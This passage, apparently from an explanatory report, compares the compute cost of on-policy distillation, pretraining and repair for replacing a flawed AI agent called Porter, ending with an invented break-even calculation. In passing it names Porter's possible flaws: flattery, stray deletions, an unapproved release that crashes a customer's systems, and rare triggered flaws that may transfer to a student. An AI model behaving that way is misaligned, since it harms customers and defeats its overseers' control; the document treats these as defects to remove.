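Whether on-policy distillation takes less compute than plain imitation of a teacher's text can depend on whether the count includes writing that text. Thinking Machines started with a student that had imitated 400,000 teacher-written answers and scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% with about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. The company extrapolates that imitation would have needed about 2 million answers to reach 70%. That would have taken 9 times as much compute as distillation if the answers already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher still had to write them.

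*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports nearly the reverse. In its two set-ups, multi-teacher on-policy distillation cost 14.8 and 23.1 times as much as supervised fine-tuning. This paper compared complete training runs, while Thinking Machines compared the cost of reaching a given score. Imitation brings large gains at first, then smaller ones. Porter's developers might therefore begin with imitation and use on-policy distillation only for what the student still lacks.

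The developers could also reduce the compute needed for the on-policy stage. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), the student writes all its answers before training begins, and the teacher scores them once. A hundred training steps take about 5 GPU-hours this way, compared with 56.8 for the standard method. Some of that saving may come from shorter answers, since for some pairs of models this method capped answers at a quarter of the standard length. With Porter, the developers could check its scores on risky steps in the stored runs before the student learned from any of them.

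### Copying pretraining

Every language-model student in the table started from a pretrained network. In Redwood Research's proposal, Greenblatt expects distilling skills learned through reinforcement learning to keep taking very little compute, but he is less sure about pretraining. He thinks distilling a pretrained model probably takes less compute than training the original did, but he doesn't know whether a developer could use GPT-4.5 to produce an equally good base model with a fifth of the compute. Thinking Machines calls pretraining very difficult to distil, because it takes in so much information and the resulting weights are partly specific to each network.

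Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the question with networks of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They estimate the total compute as

C ≈ 3·F_S·D_S + F_T·D_S + 3·F_T·D_T

Here F_S and F_T are the operations the student and teacher need to process one token, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The three terms cover the student's training, the teacher's predictions for the student and the teacher's own training. Porter is already trained, so the last term adds no new compute. If the student is the same size as Porter, both need F operations to process a token, and distillation takes 4F operations per training token where ordinary training takes 3F. Distillation then saves compute only if the student needs less than three quarters of the tokens that ordinary training would use. To reach Greenblatt's figure of one fifth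 of the compute, the student would have to need only 15% of those tokens.

In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, distillation always lost its advantage over ordinary pretraining once the compute budget was large enough, and that threshold was higher for larger students. When the compute also included training a teacher for only one student, ordinary pretraining was better at every budget. As in on-policy distillation, a stronger teacher sometimes produced a worse student. The researchers measured how well their models predicted web text, and an agent's skills might transfer differently. Lee and colleagues' UNDO, a related method that starts from partly randomised weights, took 60–80% of the compute of training from scratch.

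A student that started from random weights would need to recover what pretraining provides, which by a rough estimate would take far more compute than the distillation itself. Qwen3 was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training an 8-billion-parameter model on all of them takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Thinking Machines' on-policy stage, which improved a model of that size, used about a ten-thousandth as many. Including the earlier imitation stage and the teacher's text generation, the total was less than a thousandth of the pretraining compute.

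Greenblatt also points out that distillation could become less efficient if future models reason mainly in internal states instead of readable text. The student would then have to work out much more from the same inputs and outputs.

### What the compute figures leave out

Published figures usually cover only the student's final training run. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) gives 16.42 GPU-hours for a student trained with its own method. That figure covers training up to the checkpoint the researchers selected and excludes the reinforcement learning that prepared the teacher. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* leaves out generating examples with the teachers, testing, and searching for good training settings. In the *DeepSeek-V4* pipeline, each teacher needs its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before distillation can begin. Porter's developers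 already have their teacher, but they would still have to repair it on the distillation tasks and filter its work.

Repeated runs also increase the compute needed. The experiments in *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026), a comparison of training methods for language-model agents, took 132 runs and 12,124 GPU-hours, an average of 92 GPU-hours per run. Testing the agents during training took 1,515 of those hours, about an eighth of the total. Porter's developers would need far fewer runs, but they would still want several students to choose from.

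Each student would also need its own safety audit. The benchmark tests in that study measured success at tasks, so the developers would have to search separately for rare or triggered flaws. They would have to test a repaired Porter too, but if the repair changed little else, they could still use their records of the old Porter's behavior as a guide. Those records would be less useful for a new network.

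Some of the original training may be impossible to repeat. The balloon agent's successors had no replay data from the simulator that trained it. Agarwal and colleagues add that when each agent builds on an earlier one, reproducing the last agent from scratch means reproducing the whole chain, which can cost more than training a new agent without the chain. If Porter's developers had deleted old tickets at their customers' request, a new network could not train on those tickets, but Porter's weights might still hold skills learned from them.

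A new network may also fail to learn some of the old one's skills. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* compares the student with its best teacher on twelve benchmarks. The student did better than the teacher on eight and was within a point of it on two others, so an average would hide how far it fell short on the remaining two. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it scored 45.4 to the teacher's 51.7, which means distillation had closed less than a third of the original gap. On creative writing it fell from 90.1 to 86.2, even though the best teacher for that skill was the student's own earlier version. These two results contradict the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain.

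Fine-tuning a flawed model can also weaken skills it already has. Thinking Machines fine-tuned a finished assistant on a mixture of company documents and chat examples. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. In another test, even training a model on its own unedited answers made it worse at following instructions. On-policy distillation, with the original assistant as teacher, brought the first model's instruction-following score back to 83% without losing the new knowledge. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a similar last step for GLM-5, which uses an earlier checkpoint to restore skills lost during later training.

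Porter's developers could use the same remedy after a repair, with the unrepaired Porter as the teacher. They would have to leave out the situations in which the teacher misbehaves, because imitating it there could undo the repair.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how the costs and risks combine. Let 100 units be the cost of Porter's original training, including pretraining. Repair costs 5 units and leaves a 30% chance that the flaw survives. Distillation into a network with random weights costs 70 units and leaves a 10% chance. If a surviving flaw would cost L units in damage and later work, distillation is the cheaper choice when

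70 + 0.1·L < 5 + 0.3·L

that is, when L > 65 / 0.2 = 325 units. The flaw would have to do more than three times as much damage as Porter cost to train. Flattery probably never would, but one unapproved release that took down a large customer's systems might.

The answer changes if the fresh network is the base model. Suppose distillation then takes 8 units, nearly all for filtering and testing.

| Distillation into | Cost of distillation | Chance that the flaw survives it | Distillation pays when L exceeds |
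|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 70 | 10% | 325 |
| The base model | 8 | 10% | 15 |
| The base model, with more hidden transfer | 8 | 20% | 30 |
| The base model, with 20 units of lost skill | 28 | 10% | 115 |
| The base model, with the cause left in place | 8 | 30% | Never |

Starting from the base model makes distillation worth considering even for fairly minor flaws. Shared starting weights may transfer more of the flaw, but in this example that only doubles the break-even point. Lost skill matters more, since every 10 units of it raise the break-even point by 50. In the last row, distillation is no more likely than repair to remove the flaw, so the extra 3 units bring no benefit.

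The developers can also repair Porter first, test it, and distil only if the test finds the flaw. Let t be the share of surviving flaws that the test catches. With random starting weights, and assuming that the test is free and that the two methods fail independently, the expected cost is

5 + 21·t + (0.3 − 0.27·t)·L

A test that catches half of the surviving flaws raises the level of damage at which immediate distillation becomes the better choice from 325 units to about 840. If the test catches three quarters, repairing first is better however much damage the flaw could do. The developers could easily run such a test for flattery, but probably not for stray deletions, which a partial repair would make even rarer.
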